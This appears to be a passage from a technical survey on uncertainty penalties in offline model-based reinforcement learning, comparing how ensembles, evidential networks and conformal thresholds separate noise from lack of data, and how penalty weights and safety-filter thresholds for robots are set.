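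The theory behind uncertainty penalties concerns the model's error, whatever its cause, so the expected error is a better reference for a penalty than the posterior variance. By that standard, an ensemble's aleatoric and epistemic estimates are moderately too entangled. Their correlation of 0.36 is still far below the 0.78 or more found on ImageNet, but the settings differ. Wizgall and colleagues measured variance in predictions of a single number, while Mucsányi and colleagues measured mutual information in image classification.

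In theory, ensemble members reproduce the σ/√n effect only if they train on different samples of the noise. In these tests, however, resampling the data made almost no difference to the correlation. Either noise affects the disagreement between real networks in other ways, or the noisy inputs in these tasks were harder to learn for reasons other than the noise.

Evidential methods do worst in the table, and their training loss partly explains why. The extra term usually added to the loss is proportional to the absolute prediction error multiplied by 2ν + α, where ν is meant to act like a number of observations. Even when the predicted mean is perfect, the average absolute error is about 0.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so the term pushes ν down ten times as hard where the noise is ten times as large. Since the epistemic estimate is the noise estimate divided by ν, a noisy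 region appears unexplored no matter how much data it has.

An estimate can have low excess entanglement and still be inaccurate. Random numbers would be uncorrelated with the noise estimate, so their excess relative to the posterior variance would be −0.42, but they would be useless as a penalty.

### Adding noise on purpose

A more direct test is to change the noise and see how the epistemic estimate responds. De Jong and colleagues did this in a February 2026 revision of their paper, using four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They randomly changed the labels of between 0% and 100% of the training examples, in steps of 10%. In a companion test, they kept the labels and trained on between 1% and 100% of the data. They used the drop in accuracy to measure how much true uncertainty each change added.

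The results depended mainly on the formula. When mutual information was the epistemic estimate, adding label noise to CIFAR-10 changed the estimate only a little, but it fell when all the labels were random. Mutual information must fall in that case, because the total entropy has an upper limit and the entropy from the noise already reaches it. A dynamics model that predicts positions has no such limit on its entropy.

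The other formula uses the scores a network computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, the program draws scores at random around their average, with a spread equal to the disagreement between models, and computes the entropy of the resulting prediction. This estimate rose with label noise, and the correlation was above 0.725 across the datasets. The formula makes such a rise likely because it counts all the entropy of that prediction as epistemic, even when the models don't disagree. If every model predicts the same 50% chance of heads for a coin, the spread is zero, but the formula still gives an epistemic uncertainty of 0.693 nats.

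In the companion test, the ensemble's epistemic estimate had a correlation above 0.95 with the loss of data. The noise estimate should have stayed level, but on CIFAR-10 it usually rose as data were added. This kind of error does little harm to a penalty that ignores the noise estimate.

Whether a flat epistemic estimate is correct depends on the measure. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, derive an approximation that makes this easy to see:

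mutual information ≈ ½ Σ (variance of pₖ / mean of pₖ)

Here pₖ is the probability that a model gives to class k, and the variance and mean are taken across the models. After n tosses of a coin with probability p of heads, the variance of the estimated probability is about p(1 − p)/n, so the sum is about 1/(2n) for any p. For 100 tosses this is 0.005 nats, the same as in regions A and B earlier. But the variance rises from 0.0009 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time to 0.0025 for a fair one. More label noise should therefore increase a penalty based on the variance of the predictions but leave mutual information roughly unchanged.

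Toure and Stephens also tested their approximation with label noise. When they trained the whole network in a Bayesian way, it responded less to the noise than exact mutual information did, but both measures got worse when training started from a pretrained network. De Jong and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuned models behave differently from models trained from scratch. On ImageNet, an ensemble trained from scratch met both of their requirements for epistemic uncertainty, though its noise estimate still failed one of them. Mucsányi and colleagues started from pretrained networks on ImageNet, which may account for part of the entanglement they found. The dynamics-model ensembles described earlier start from random weights, so the results for models trained from scratch are probably more relevant to them.

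Forecasting further ahead adds noise without corrupting the data. Kondylatos, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting*, predicted fires around the Mediterranean one to ten days in advance. The noise estimate rose with the length of the forecast, while the epistemic estimate stayed about the same. A good separation should give this pattern, but the true uncertainties are unknown. The two estimates were largely redundant on easy cases and gave different information mainly on difficult ones.

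The separation was less clean in a test with noisy examples in a model's input. Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on sums of the form z = ax + by with remainders. The model never saw a and b and had to infer them from up to 32 worked examples in its input. As the researchers replaced a growing share of the answers in those examples with random numbers, both the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rose. The epistemic estimate rose more for a method that models uncertainty only in the network's last layer than for one that models it in all the weights.

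Not all of that rise is leakage. The final question always had a single correct answer, so the corrupted examples made the model less sure of a and b without making the answer random, and more good examples would have helped. The noise estimate also fell as Qchohi and Rossi supplied more examples, so part of what it measured was reducible. The formula counts uncertainty as epistemic only if different versions of the weights disagree. If every version is unsure of a and b in the same way, that uncertainty is counted as noise. The same could happen in a dynamics model that infers the current wind from the robot's last few movements.

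The test closest to an uncertainty penalty comes from *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026), a method for safe reinforcement learning. It trains five critics, which are networks that predict future safety costs, and penalises actions on which they disagree. For 15 fixed policies, the researchers removed one region of the training data and retrained the critics. They compared these critics with others trained on equally small datasets without the deliberate gap, and with others trained on targets with added noise.

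They measured how often disagreement was higher for a situation from the removed region than for one from elsewhere, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the two results they report, removing the region raised this score by 0.168 and 0.099 compared with the equally small datasets, and by 0.126 and 0.110 compared with the noisy targets. If both comparisons used the same retrained critics, noise alone changed the score by only about +0.04 and −0.01, so missing data had a much larger effect than noise.

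However, the critics may have been unusually insensitive to noise. They trained on the same targets, and each left out a different random fifth of the examples at every update, so over many updates they all trained on the same noise. Hou and colleagues also caution that disagreement is not a general measure of error, because critics can all make the same mistake.

### Why detecting unfamiliar data is a weak test

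Many studies test estimates of epistemic uncertainty by checking whether they are higher on data from a different source than the training data, a task called out-of-distribution detection. This test doesn't require knowing the true uncertainty. But an unfamiliar input can still be easy to predict if the function is simple there, and even data from the training source can include inputs that are hard to predict because few similar examples exist.

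Wizgall and colleagues ran two experiments in which they trained their methods on the chemical measurements of white wines, then used the epistemic estimates to tell red wines from white wines held out of training. In the first experiment, which used all the wines, the best methods told a random red wine from a random white one about 98% of the time. A simple measure of distance from the training data did equally well. The methods ranked much as they did in the main benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.78.

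The second experiment used red and white wines selected to be equally far from the training data. The red wines still had unusual combinations of features, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity. The correlation between the methods' ranking in this experiment and their ranking on the main benchmark was now between −0.02 and 0.28, depending on the definition of epistemic uncertainty.

| | Success at telling red from white | Median estimate, red ÷ white | Correlation with true variance, distance held fixed |
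|---|---|---|---|
| True posterior variance | 0.643 | 1.36 | – |
| Ensemble, same data | 0.666 | 1.49 | 0.37 |
| Ensemble, resampled data | 0.639 | 1.30 | 0.43 |
| VLGP | 0.534 | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| SNGP with noise output | 0.547 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

(The figures for the true variance, the ratios and the correlations come from the tasks with Gaussian-process functions, where the posterior is exact.)

A classifier trained to recognise red wine succeeded 95% of the time on the same selection, but using the true posterior variance succeeded only 64% of the time. So even a perfect epistemic estimate would score poorly on this test. VLGP and SNGP generally tracked the true variance much better than the ensembles did, but their estimates captured almost none of its increase on the red wines.

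That failure matters for offline learning because a policy searching for high predicted rewards may combine a familiar position with a familiar speed even though the two never occurred together in the log. The ensembles responded to new combinations like this, so they may be the safer choice for a penalty even though they ranked lower in the benchmark. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one pair of datasets and an average of 134 wines of each colour.

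When all the wines in the wine data were included, adding the noise estimate back to the epistemic one lowered the success rate of one method from 0.982 to 0.735 and of another from 0.950 to 0.619. A threshold on total uncertainty would have a similar weakness if it were used to detect unexplored states.

### What a penalty designer can assume

Ensemble disagreement is a reasonable starting point for a penalty meant to exclude noise. It rises when data are missing, and its entanglement with the noise estimate is modest in the tests with known uncertainty. It should still be somewhat higher in noisy places, and removing that effect as well would require mutual information or a similar measure. Evidential networks meet Charpentier and colleagues' requirements in theory, but they are risky to use without further checks.

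These tests are little help in choosing the penalty weight. If every uncertainty estimate became a hundred times larger, the rank correlation would stay the same but the penalty would be a hundred times larger. A good ranking helps a threshold flag the right states first, but does not determine where to set it.

The tests also score estimates over a broad sample of inputs, whereas training pushes a policy toward inputs where the model is too optimistic. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on HalfCheetah, the penalties tracked the model's error less closely on steps where a policy had exploited the model. A method that does well on wine or concrete datasets could also become less accurate under a policy that exploits the model.

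Of the tests in this group, only the one by Hou and colleagues involves a control task, and it concerns predicted costs rather than next states. A designer can run a version of their experiment on a robot's own log by adding artificial noise to the recorded drift on the embankment. If the noise doubles the drift's standard deviation from 6 to 12 centimetres, the standard error of the average drift should also double. If the disagreement between retrained models rises much more than twofold, the penalty still includes random variation from the wind.

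## Setting the penalty weight and the threshold

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, tested how much the penalty weight λ matters by training the four-legged robot ANYmal D to walk at a commanded velocity. They fitted a dynamics model with five prediction heads to data from an expert walking policy, then trained new policies inside the model with different values of λ. The penalty was λ times the variance of the five predicted means, so it left out the predicted noise.

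At λ = 0.5 or less, the policies earned high rewards in the model by exploiting its errors, but outside the model the robot often collided with something or failed to walk. At λ = 1.0 it walked well. At λ = 2.0 or more it stood in place or made small, ineffective movements, even though standing still earned little reward. The main reward term gave up to 1 point per step for matching the commanded velocity, and its formula gives only about 0.02 points to a robot that stands still when commanded to walk at half a metre per second.

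The model's noise estimate was low, so the weight alone can make a policy too cautious. An engineer whose robot won't move therefore can't conclude that noise has inflated the penalty. Halving the successful weight and doubling it both led to failure, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that each task may need its own value.

Zymla and colleagues repeated the experiment in simulation with their own model. As λ rose, the gap between the returns in the model and in the simulator shrank, but so did the task reward in the model. A small gap is therefore not enough to show that the weight is right, because a robot that stands still also performs as predicted.

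### A weight tuned in a quiet environment

Suppose an engineer tunes λ on calm days and then applies it to a log recorded in strong wind. If the penalty uses total spread, gusts increase the penalty. Lowering λ to compensate also weakens the penalty in calm, unexplored places, where it matters most.

Wind also affects a penalty on disagreement. When disagreement comes mainly from noise, the variance of the members' means is proportional to σ²/n, so a 41% increase in the noise's standard deviation doubles that variance. With the formula of Li and colleagues, λ = 1 would then subtract as much reward as λ = 2 did before. Recording twice as many trips would cancel the increase. Doubling the weight was enough to keep ANYmal D standing still, although little of that robot's disagreement can have come from noise, so a 41% rise in noise would have had little effect on its penalty.

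Some of the extra penalty is justified because the predicted mean is less accurate in strong wind. But the typical error grows by 41% while the penalty doubles. A penalty on the standard deviation of the means would grow in proportion to the error.

One way to make a weight transferable is to divide the disagreement by its average over the dataset. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) does this. If the wind raises the disagreement by the same factor everywhere, the division cancels the change, but it can't correct for noise that differs between regions. Suppose 90% of the log comes from region A, which is quiet and well explored, and 10% from region B, which is noisy and equally well explored. If their epistemic standard deviations are 0.01 and 0.1, the average is 0.019, so the scaled values are 0.5 in A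 and 5.3 in B. Region C, which is quiet but barely explored, also gets 5.3.

### Thresholds taken from the dataset

A threshold needs a reference level too. Kidambi and colleagues base it on the disagreement between ensemble members, measured across the dataset. On the Hopper task, in which a one-legged robot learns to hop, they varied the threshold and got the best real returns at an intermediate level of caution. A strict threshold made it hard for the learning algorithm to find a good policy in the model, while a loose one made learning easier but could lower the real return.

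In those experiments, a simulated episode ended with no extra penalty when the robot reached an unknown state. Kidambi and colleagues found that the size of the penalty hardly mattered as long as it did not become a bonus. This probably depends on the task. Hopper gives a reward for every step the robot stays upright, so ending the episode early already loses reward. If a delivery robot instead lost reward at every step for the energy it used, ending the episode early could increase its total reward, and it might learn to seek out unknown states.

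Small differences in the formula also matter in a noisy environment. MOReL compares the members' predicted means, but *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the distance as the expected gap between next states sampled from two members. For two identical, perfect models of the embankment, that gap would average 1.13σ, or 6.8 centimetres, no matter how many trips the log contained. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions only a difference between the models' predictions, which could mean either version. Someone who implemented the sampled version might never notice the difference on a deterministic benchmark.

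### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from a quantile of scores on held-out data, so that a stated error rate holds under stated assumptions. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses it in a safety filter, which checks each action a robot is about to take and substitutes a backup if the action looks unsafe. The filter works with a world model, which compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent) and predicts how those numbers will change. The filter treats a predicted step as a failure if it leads to a known hazard or its epistemic uncertainty exceeds the threshold.

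Steps within a trajectory depend on each other, so Seo and colleagues calibrate on whole trajectories. They first choose what share of steps in a trajectory may exceed the threshold. They then score each held-out trajectory by the lowest threshold that would keep it within that share. With 99 trajectories and an error rate of 5%, the final threshold is the 95th smallest score. A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of staying within the allowed share.

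This guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover how many unfamiliar steps the filter catches or whether the model is accurate on the steps it accepts.

In a test on a simulated car that drives at a constant speed and can only steer, the filter with the calibrated threshold classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe states correctly. Lowering the threshold by 0.3 reduced accuracy on safe states to 85%, while raising it by 0.3 reduced accuracy on unsafe states to 43%.

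In a second task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The table shows the results over 1,000 starting positions. A timeout means the arm neither succeeded nor failed.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known hazards only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Also variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Also largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% |
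| Also information-based measure | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The information-based measure is a variant of mutual information that is easier to compute. It prevented about as many failures as the variance of the means, with far fewer timeouts. The variance of the means is what we have called disagreement, though Seo and colleagues call it "total uncertainty" and attribute the timeouts to noise. Noise can still raise disagreement through the σ/√n effect, whereas the information-based measure is relative to the noise.

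The results only partly fit this explanation. The largest predicted variance responds to noise most directly, yet it caused far fewer timeouts than the variance of the means. Seo and colleagues did not vary the noise, so something else about the measures may have caused the difference in timeouts.

### One threshold for regions with different noise

The three regions show how a single calibrated threshold can fail. Suppose again that 90% of the calibration data come from A and 10% from B. The score is the epistemic standard deviation, which is 0.01 in A and 0.1 in both B and C.

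The 85% quantile of the scores is 0.01. This threshold keeps its promise to flag at most 15% of familiar data, since it flags only 10%, but that 10% is all of region B. The 95% quantile is 0.1, which accepts B but also accepts C, where the model has seen a single observation. No other quantile does better, because B and C have the same score. (Real scores would scatter around these values, so the errors would be less absolute.)

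The stated error rate also depends on the new policy visiting the regions in the same proportions as in the log. If the policy spends half its time in B, the 85% threshold flags half its steps. A policy trained to find higher rewards will usually change the proportions, so the error rate may no longer hold.

Calibrating on whole trajectories does not solve this. Suppose every trip spends a tenth of its steps on the embankment. If the designer allows 5% of the steps in a trip to exceed the threshold, every trip scores 0.1, and the threshold accepts C. If the designer allows 20%, every trip scores 0.01, and the filter flags the embankment on every trip. The error rate for whole trips does not change either result, because all the trips have the same score.

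### Dividing by the noise

Dividing the epistemic standard deviation by the predicted noise separates the regions.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Noise, σ | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Ratio | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Every quantile of the calibration ratios is now 0.1, and a threshold at that value accepts A and B and rejects C. In this simple model the ratio equals 1/√n, so the threshold sets a minimum number of observations. The mutual information is ½ ln(1 + ratio²), which depends only on the ratio and increases with it. A threshold on an information-based measure, such as the one Seo and colleagues use, is therefore already scaled by the noise.

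One drawback of the scaling is that it ignores the absolute size of the error. A region with a noise level of 10 and 100 observations also has a ratio of 0.1, but its predicted mean is typically off by 1.0, ten times as much as in C. Beside a steep drop, that error could be serious. A designer can add a separate limit on the epistemic standard deviation, based on the task (for example, on the width of the path). If the limits are 0.2 for the ratio and 0.5 for the standard deviation, A and B pass, C fails on the ratio, and the very noisy region fails on the standard deviation.

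The other drawback is that the noise estimate is least reliable where data are scarce. One observation in C is not enough to estimate how much outcomes vary there, so the variance head has to extrapolate from other regions. If it predicts a noise level of 1, as in B, the ratio in C drops to 0.1 and the region passes. The ratio also drops if the variance head counts the effect of a loose kerbstone as noise from gusts. Overestimating the noise therefore makes a noise-scaled threshold too permissive, even though it would make a penalty on total spread too cautious.

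Where data are scarce, a cautious designer could use the lowest noise level found anywhere in the log, which would raise the ratio in C back to 1.0. This requires another way to tell where data are scarce, such as distance from the training data.

### Separate and adaptive thresholds

Calibrating each region separately avoids the division. The threshold would be 0.01 in A and 0.1 in B, and neither region would lose its well-explored steps. At an error rate of 5%, conformal calibration needs at least 19 held-out trajectories per region, because with fewer the formula gives a rank higher than the number of scores. Region C has too little data to calibrate a threshold, so the designer has to choose a default, such as treating the whole region as unknown.

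The result then depends on where the designer draws the region boundaries. If C belongs to the same region as A, a threshold of 0.01 correctly rejects it, but if C lies next to the embankment and the designer groups it with B, C passes.

*CubeDAgger* (Kobayashi, 2026), a method for learning from a human expert's corrections, adapts the ensemble to the threshold instead of the threshold to the ensemble. Kobayashi argues that the right threshold for disagreement is hard to know in advance, because nobody knows how much the members will differ after training. The method therefore adds a term to the training loss that pushes every member's action to within the threshold of the expert's action. In a penalty for offline learning this could backfire, because it might also reduce the members' disagreement in places where they should differ.

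A threshold can also adapt while the robot is running. The safety filter in Cao and Bansal (2026), *When World Models Lie*, compares each predicted latent with the one inferred from the next camera image. It uses the recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction and judges an action by the worst state within that radius. In their experiments, the filter lowered an internal error rate by 0.04 whenever a step's error exceeded the radius, which tended to widen the radius, and raised the rate by 0.01 otherwise. The two changes balance when the error exceeds the radius on one step in five.

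This approach can detect mistakes that all the ensemble members share. Cao and Bansal simulated a car that entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble members in Seo and colleagues' filter kept agreeing, so the uncertainty stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. But the prediction error rose immediately, and the adaptive filter steered the car away. In a robot-arm task with other mismatches between the model and reality, Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures of all but often left the arm stalled.

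However, an observed prediction error always includes the noise, so even a perfect model of the embankment would need a radius of about 7.7 centimetres to cover 80% of its errors. The filter caps its radius, but the cap comes from prediction errors on held-out trajectories, which also include the noise. The adaptive radius can help detect when the model is wrong, but it doesn't distinguish unexplored places from windy ones. It also needs real observations, so it can't guide a policy during offline training.

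### Excess caution without noise

Even a correctly calibrated threshold can reject many safe actions if the model lacks an important input. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) study this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated maze where a planner steers a ball towards a goal. A randomly placed block is visible only in the camera image. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the action or while braking afterwards.

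Seo and colleagues calibrate the threshold on familiar data, which limits false alarms. Mootz and colleagues calibrate it on unsafe actions, which limits how many of them the filter accepts. They set this acceptance rate to 2% for three designs that use different latents. The first uses the latent of an ordinary world model, the second uses the latent of a world model also trained on safety labels, and the third uses the latent of a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

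They measure how much caution each latent makes unavoidable by grouping similar latents and actions into cells. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe actions, a filter that makes one decision per cell has to reject the safe ones to reject the unsafe ones. They call the share of all safe actions that fall in such mixed cells the overlap, and prove that it is the smallest share of safe actions such a filter can reject without accepting any unsafe action in the data.

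| | World model | World model with safety labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Unsafe actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe because of the block, accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

(The filters in the lower four rows use a trained classifier, which can make different decisions within a cell.) All three accepted about 2% of unsafe actions, but the one with the separate encoder rejected half as many safe ones, and the planner reached as many goals with it as without a filter. The filter with the ordinary world model met its 2% target on average but accepted 15% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. This is the same weakness as in the three-region example, where an average error rate hides a much higher rate in one group.

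The maze is deterministic, so noise did not cause the caution. But a filter whose latent leaves out the block has the same problem as a robot without a wind sensor. The remedy is to add the missing information, since changing the threshold only reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. When Mootz and colleagues raised the limit on accepted unsafe actions from 2% to 20%, all three filters refused only about 4% of safe actions.

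The evidence comes from one environment, and the classifiers may also explain part of the result. A classifier given the true positions of the ball and the block rejected 26% of safe actions, more than the classifier that used the separate encoder.

The overlap would also be hard to interpret in a random environment. If every action on the embankment had a 1% chance of ending badly, a cell with 300 logged actions would have a 95% chance of containing at least one bad outcome. The overlap would approach 100% as the log grew, even with a perfect encoder.

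### Thresholds that end simulated trajectories

Zymla and colleagues use a threshold to decide how many steps ahead a world model should predict during its own training. After a warm-up phase, they set the threshold to the typical disagreement at a chosen forecast step, such as the second. From then on, each forecast stops once the average disagreement of its training batch exceeds the threshold, though never before the fourth step. The forecasts get longer as the model improves.

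The strictest threshold, taken from the second step, worked best. It matched the accuracy of a model trained on fixed 32-step forecasts while using 72% fewer simulated steps. But when Zymla and colleagues replayed the same sequence of forecast lengths without measuring uncertainty, they got equally good accuracy. The benefit therefore came from starting with short forecasts and lengthening them, and the threshold was only a way to find a good schedule.

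The quality of the uncertainty estimate still mattered. With dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.4, the forecasts never got longer than the four-step minimum, and long-range accuracy was poor. Zymla and colleagues note that their threshold has no coverage guarantee and suggest that conformal calibration could provide one.

Ni and colleagues end a simulated training trajectory when the disagreement exceeds a chosen quantile of the disagreement values in the dataset. This differs from sending the policy to HALT, because the learning algorithm adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed. The policy therefore receives no direct penalty for entering a noisy region where the disagreement exceeds the threshold, but it gets no simulated training beyond that point.

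They found that strict thresholds did great harm. The scores below are averages on the scale where an expert scores 100.

| Quantile used as threshold | 100% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running tasks (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL running tasks (9 datasets) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |

If each step had an independent 10% chance of exceeding the threshold, a trajectory would last ten steps on average. The learning algorithm would then have to rely heavily on its estimate of later rewards, which tends to be too high. In these experiments, the policies failed because they were too optimistic, even though the threshold was meant to make them safer. The effect is so strong partly because Ni and colleagues don't use a penalty, which would lower those estimates.

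### Doing without a penalty

Ni and colleagues argue that offline learning often needs no explicit penalty. Their method, NEUBAY, trains an ensemble of 100 models and treats each as a possible version of the real environment. It simulates each full trajectory with one model picked at random. The policy has a memory and learns to maximise its average return over all the models, so during use it can identify which version it is in and adapt.

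They illustrate the idea with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and the log contains no plays of the second. A heavy enough penalty on disagreement makes the policy play the first machine forever. Without a penalty, the policy briefly tries the second machine and then stays with the better one, so it loses a little if the second is worse and gains a lot if the second is much better. The first machine is as noisy as a win-or-lose machine can be, but neither policy avoids it for that reason, because the penalty uses only the disagreement between the predicted means.

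NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and 3 of those improvements were statistically significant. The best competing method had a higher average than NEUBAY in each of the four groups of tasks. On the D4RL running tasks, it scored 83.6 to NEUBAY's 80.1. On AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze, the best competing model-based method scored 64.9 to NEUBAY's 28.8. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets recorded by poor policies, 5 of the 7 with medium-quality data and moderate coverage, and only 3 of the 15 with medium-quality data and narrow coverage.

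Ni and colleagues tested the uncertainty penalty by adding one to NEUBAY and varying its weight. The averages for Adroit, in which a robotic hand handles objects, and for AntMaze exclude tasks on which the method scored zero.

| λ | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL running tasks | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| NeoRL running tasks | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
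| Adroit | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On average, heavy penalties clearly hurt performance and a light one brought no benefit. But a penalty raised the score on one Hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8, and on another from 24.5 to 48.2. The comparison also favours λ = 0, because Ni and colleagues kept the other settings at the values that had worked best without a penalty.

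NEUBAY maximises an average return, so in a noisy environment a well-explored but windy path loses no reward merely because its outcomes vary. However, the running tasks have no environmental noise, so these results don't show how well NEUBAY handles noise in practice. NEUBAY also still depends on a threshold, which the recommended setting makes equal to the largest disagreement in the log. In the three-region example this is 0.1, so a simulated trajectory could run straight through C without a penalty.

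The method also depends on being able to experiment after training. A wrong guess about a slot machine wastes one play, but a delivery robot that tests an unexplored path may not be able to try again.

### Tuning with no access to the environment

Ni and colleagues chose two settings for each dataset by running the trained policies in the true environment, which they note is common practice in offline benchmarks. Li and colleagues likewise learned that λ = 1.0 was right by testing the policies outside the model. A hospital or a delivery company that uses offline learning because trials are dangerous can't tune this way.

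Kidambi and colleagues recommend less caution if the learning algorithm struggles to find a good policy in the model, and more caution if the model predicts a much higher return than the policy earns in reality. An engineer can detect the first problem offline, but detecting the second requires running the policy in the real environment.

The ANYmal D results have the same asymmetry. A policy that stands still in reality because λ is too large probably also stands still in the model, where an engineer can see it, while a policy that exploits the model's errors looks excellent there. An engineer working offline can therefore start with a large weight and lower it only until the policy performs the task in the model. This guards against using a larger weight than necessary, but the policy may still be exploiting the model's errors.

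An engineer can also test the uncertainty estimate before choosing a weight. If the log contains a thousand trips along the embankment, the engineer can remove all but ten from one stretch, retrain the ensemble, and compare its predicted drift there with the average of the removed trips. With a noise level of 6 centimetres, the average of 990 trips is accurate to about 0.2 centimetres, so nearly all of the difference is model error. Repeating the test on calm and windy stretches shows whether the estimate overstates the error where the noise is strong. A threshold is simpler to check, because the engineer only has to count the held-out steps it flags in each region. An overall rate of 10% can look harmless even if every flagged step is on the embankment.

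These checks work only where the log has enough data to estimate the true average. They also can't determine how much reward to subtract for an error of a given size, because that depends on what lies beside the path.

Some projects allow for a few trials at the end, but noise makes these less informative too. Suppose the return varies from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 5, and two weights lead to policies whose average returns differ by 1. The engineer would need about 200 trips with each policy for the difference to reach two standard errors. With only a few trips per policy, the engineer could easily choose a weight because its policy happened to drive on calm days.

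## When noise should be penalised

Whether a noisy region is safe depends on its surroundings as well as on the size of the noise. The embankment should not be penalised, because its gusts never push the robot far enough to matter, but beside a cliff the same gusts could push it over the edge. A noisy region is safe if the spread of outcomes there doesn't reach harmful states or greatly change the value, which is the reward a policy can expect from then on.

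Suppose the gusts push the robot off its line on each stretch by a random distance with a standard deviation of 6 centimetres, and the robot steers back before the next stretch. An edge runs along one side.

| Distance from the robot's line to the edge | Chance of going over, one stretch | Chance of going over, 40 stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm (wide road) | practically zero | practically zero |
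| 15 cm (close to a cliff) | 0.62% | 22% |
| 24 cm (slightly further from the cliff) | 0.003% | 0.13% |

The noise is the same in all three rows, so a penalty on the predicted standard deviation is too. This penalty makes the robot avoid the wide road as much as the cliff. It gives the robot no reason to drive 9 centimetres further from the edge, although doing so cuts the risk by a factor of more than 150. A penalty on disagreement would not depend on the distance to the edge either.

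If the average drift is also uncertain by 8 centimetres, the combined spread is 10 centimetres, and the risk per stretch at a distance of 24 centimetres rises from 0.003% to 0.8%. A fall does the same damage whether a gust or a wrong prediction caused it, which is the main argument for a penalty that covers both.

### Spread of states and spread of values

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, derive how much uncertainty about the next state matters to a policy. They assume that each ensemble member predicts a bell curve with noise σ_A, that the members' means scatter with a standard deviation of σ_E, and that the value changes by K points per unit of distance. The value of the next state then has a standard deviation of

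|K| √(σ_A² + σ_E²)

In this formula, K multiplies noise and ignorance alike. On a road so wide that a sideways push changes nothing, K is zero and the noise does no harm, however strong it is.

Rigter and colleagues turn this spread into a penalty using CVaR (conditional value at risk). CVaR at 10% is the average over the worst tenth of outcomes. For a normal distribution, it lies 1.755 standard deviations below the mean, so maximising it means maximising the mean value minus 1.755 standard deviations.

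A penalty can also measure the spread in value that comes from epistemic uncertainty alone. Luis and colleagues' QU-SAC algorithm does this by taking the total variance of the next state's value and subtracting the variance within each plausible model, averaged across the models. If all the models agree on K, the result is K²σ_E². A single setting determines whether the algorithm rewards this uncertainty, and so explores, or penalises it, and so acts cautiously.

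The table compares four measures on the robot's two paths, using the ensemble's earlier predictions. We assume that moving one centimetre sideways changes the value by 0.01 points on a wide part of the embankment, 0.5 points beside a drop and 0.1 points on the sheltered path.

| Measure | Embankment, wide | Embankment, beside a drop | Sheltered path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spread of the state (cm) | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0 |
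| Disagreement about the state (cm) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| Total spread of the value (points) | 0.06 | 3.1 | 0.50 |
| Spread of the value from ignorance (points) | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Only the two value-based measures distinguish the wide embankment from the drop. Including the noise has little effect on the value spread on the sheltered path but more than quadruples it beside the drop.

Value-based measures can also fail, because the value estimate comes from the same log as everything else. If the log contains no falls, the estimated value may hardly change near the edge, so the estimated K would be close to zero where the true K is largest. A single slope also describes a cliff poorly, because the value stays level for 15 centimetres and then drops sharply.

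Vlastelica and colleagues prefer to penalise the spread of the state because they want one model to serve many tasks, and a penalty based on a task's costs becomes invalid when the task changes. They also assume that noisy regions are hard to control. They concede that measuring noise in the state is perhaps the most questionable of their choices. The wide road illustrates the problem, since the robot's exact position there is hard to control but doesn't need to be controlled.

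### One treatment for both kinds

Rigter and colleagues' method, 1R2R, subtracts nothing from the reward. It makes the simulation pessimistic instead:

1. The program starts from a state in the dataset, and the current policy picks an action.
2. It draws ten candidate next states from the ensemble, so the candidates reflect both the members' noise and their disagreement.
3. It ranks the candidates by their estimated value.
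4. It continues from a candidate chosen at random from the worst share α. With α = 0.5 it chooses among the worst five, and with α = 0.9 it only discards the best one.
5. After one or five such steps, the simulated transitions join the training data. Half of each training batch is simulated and half is real.

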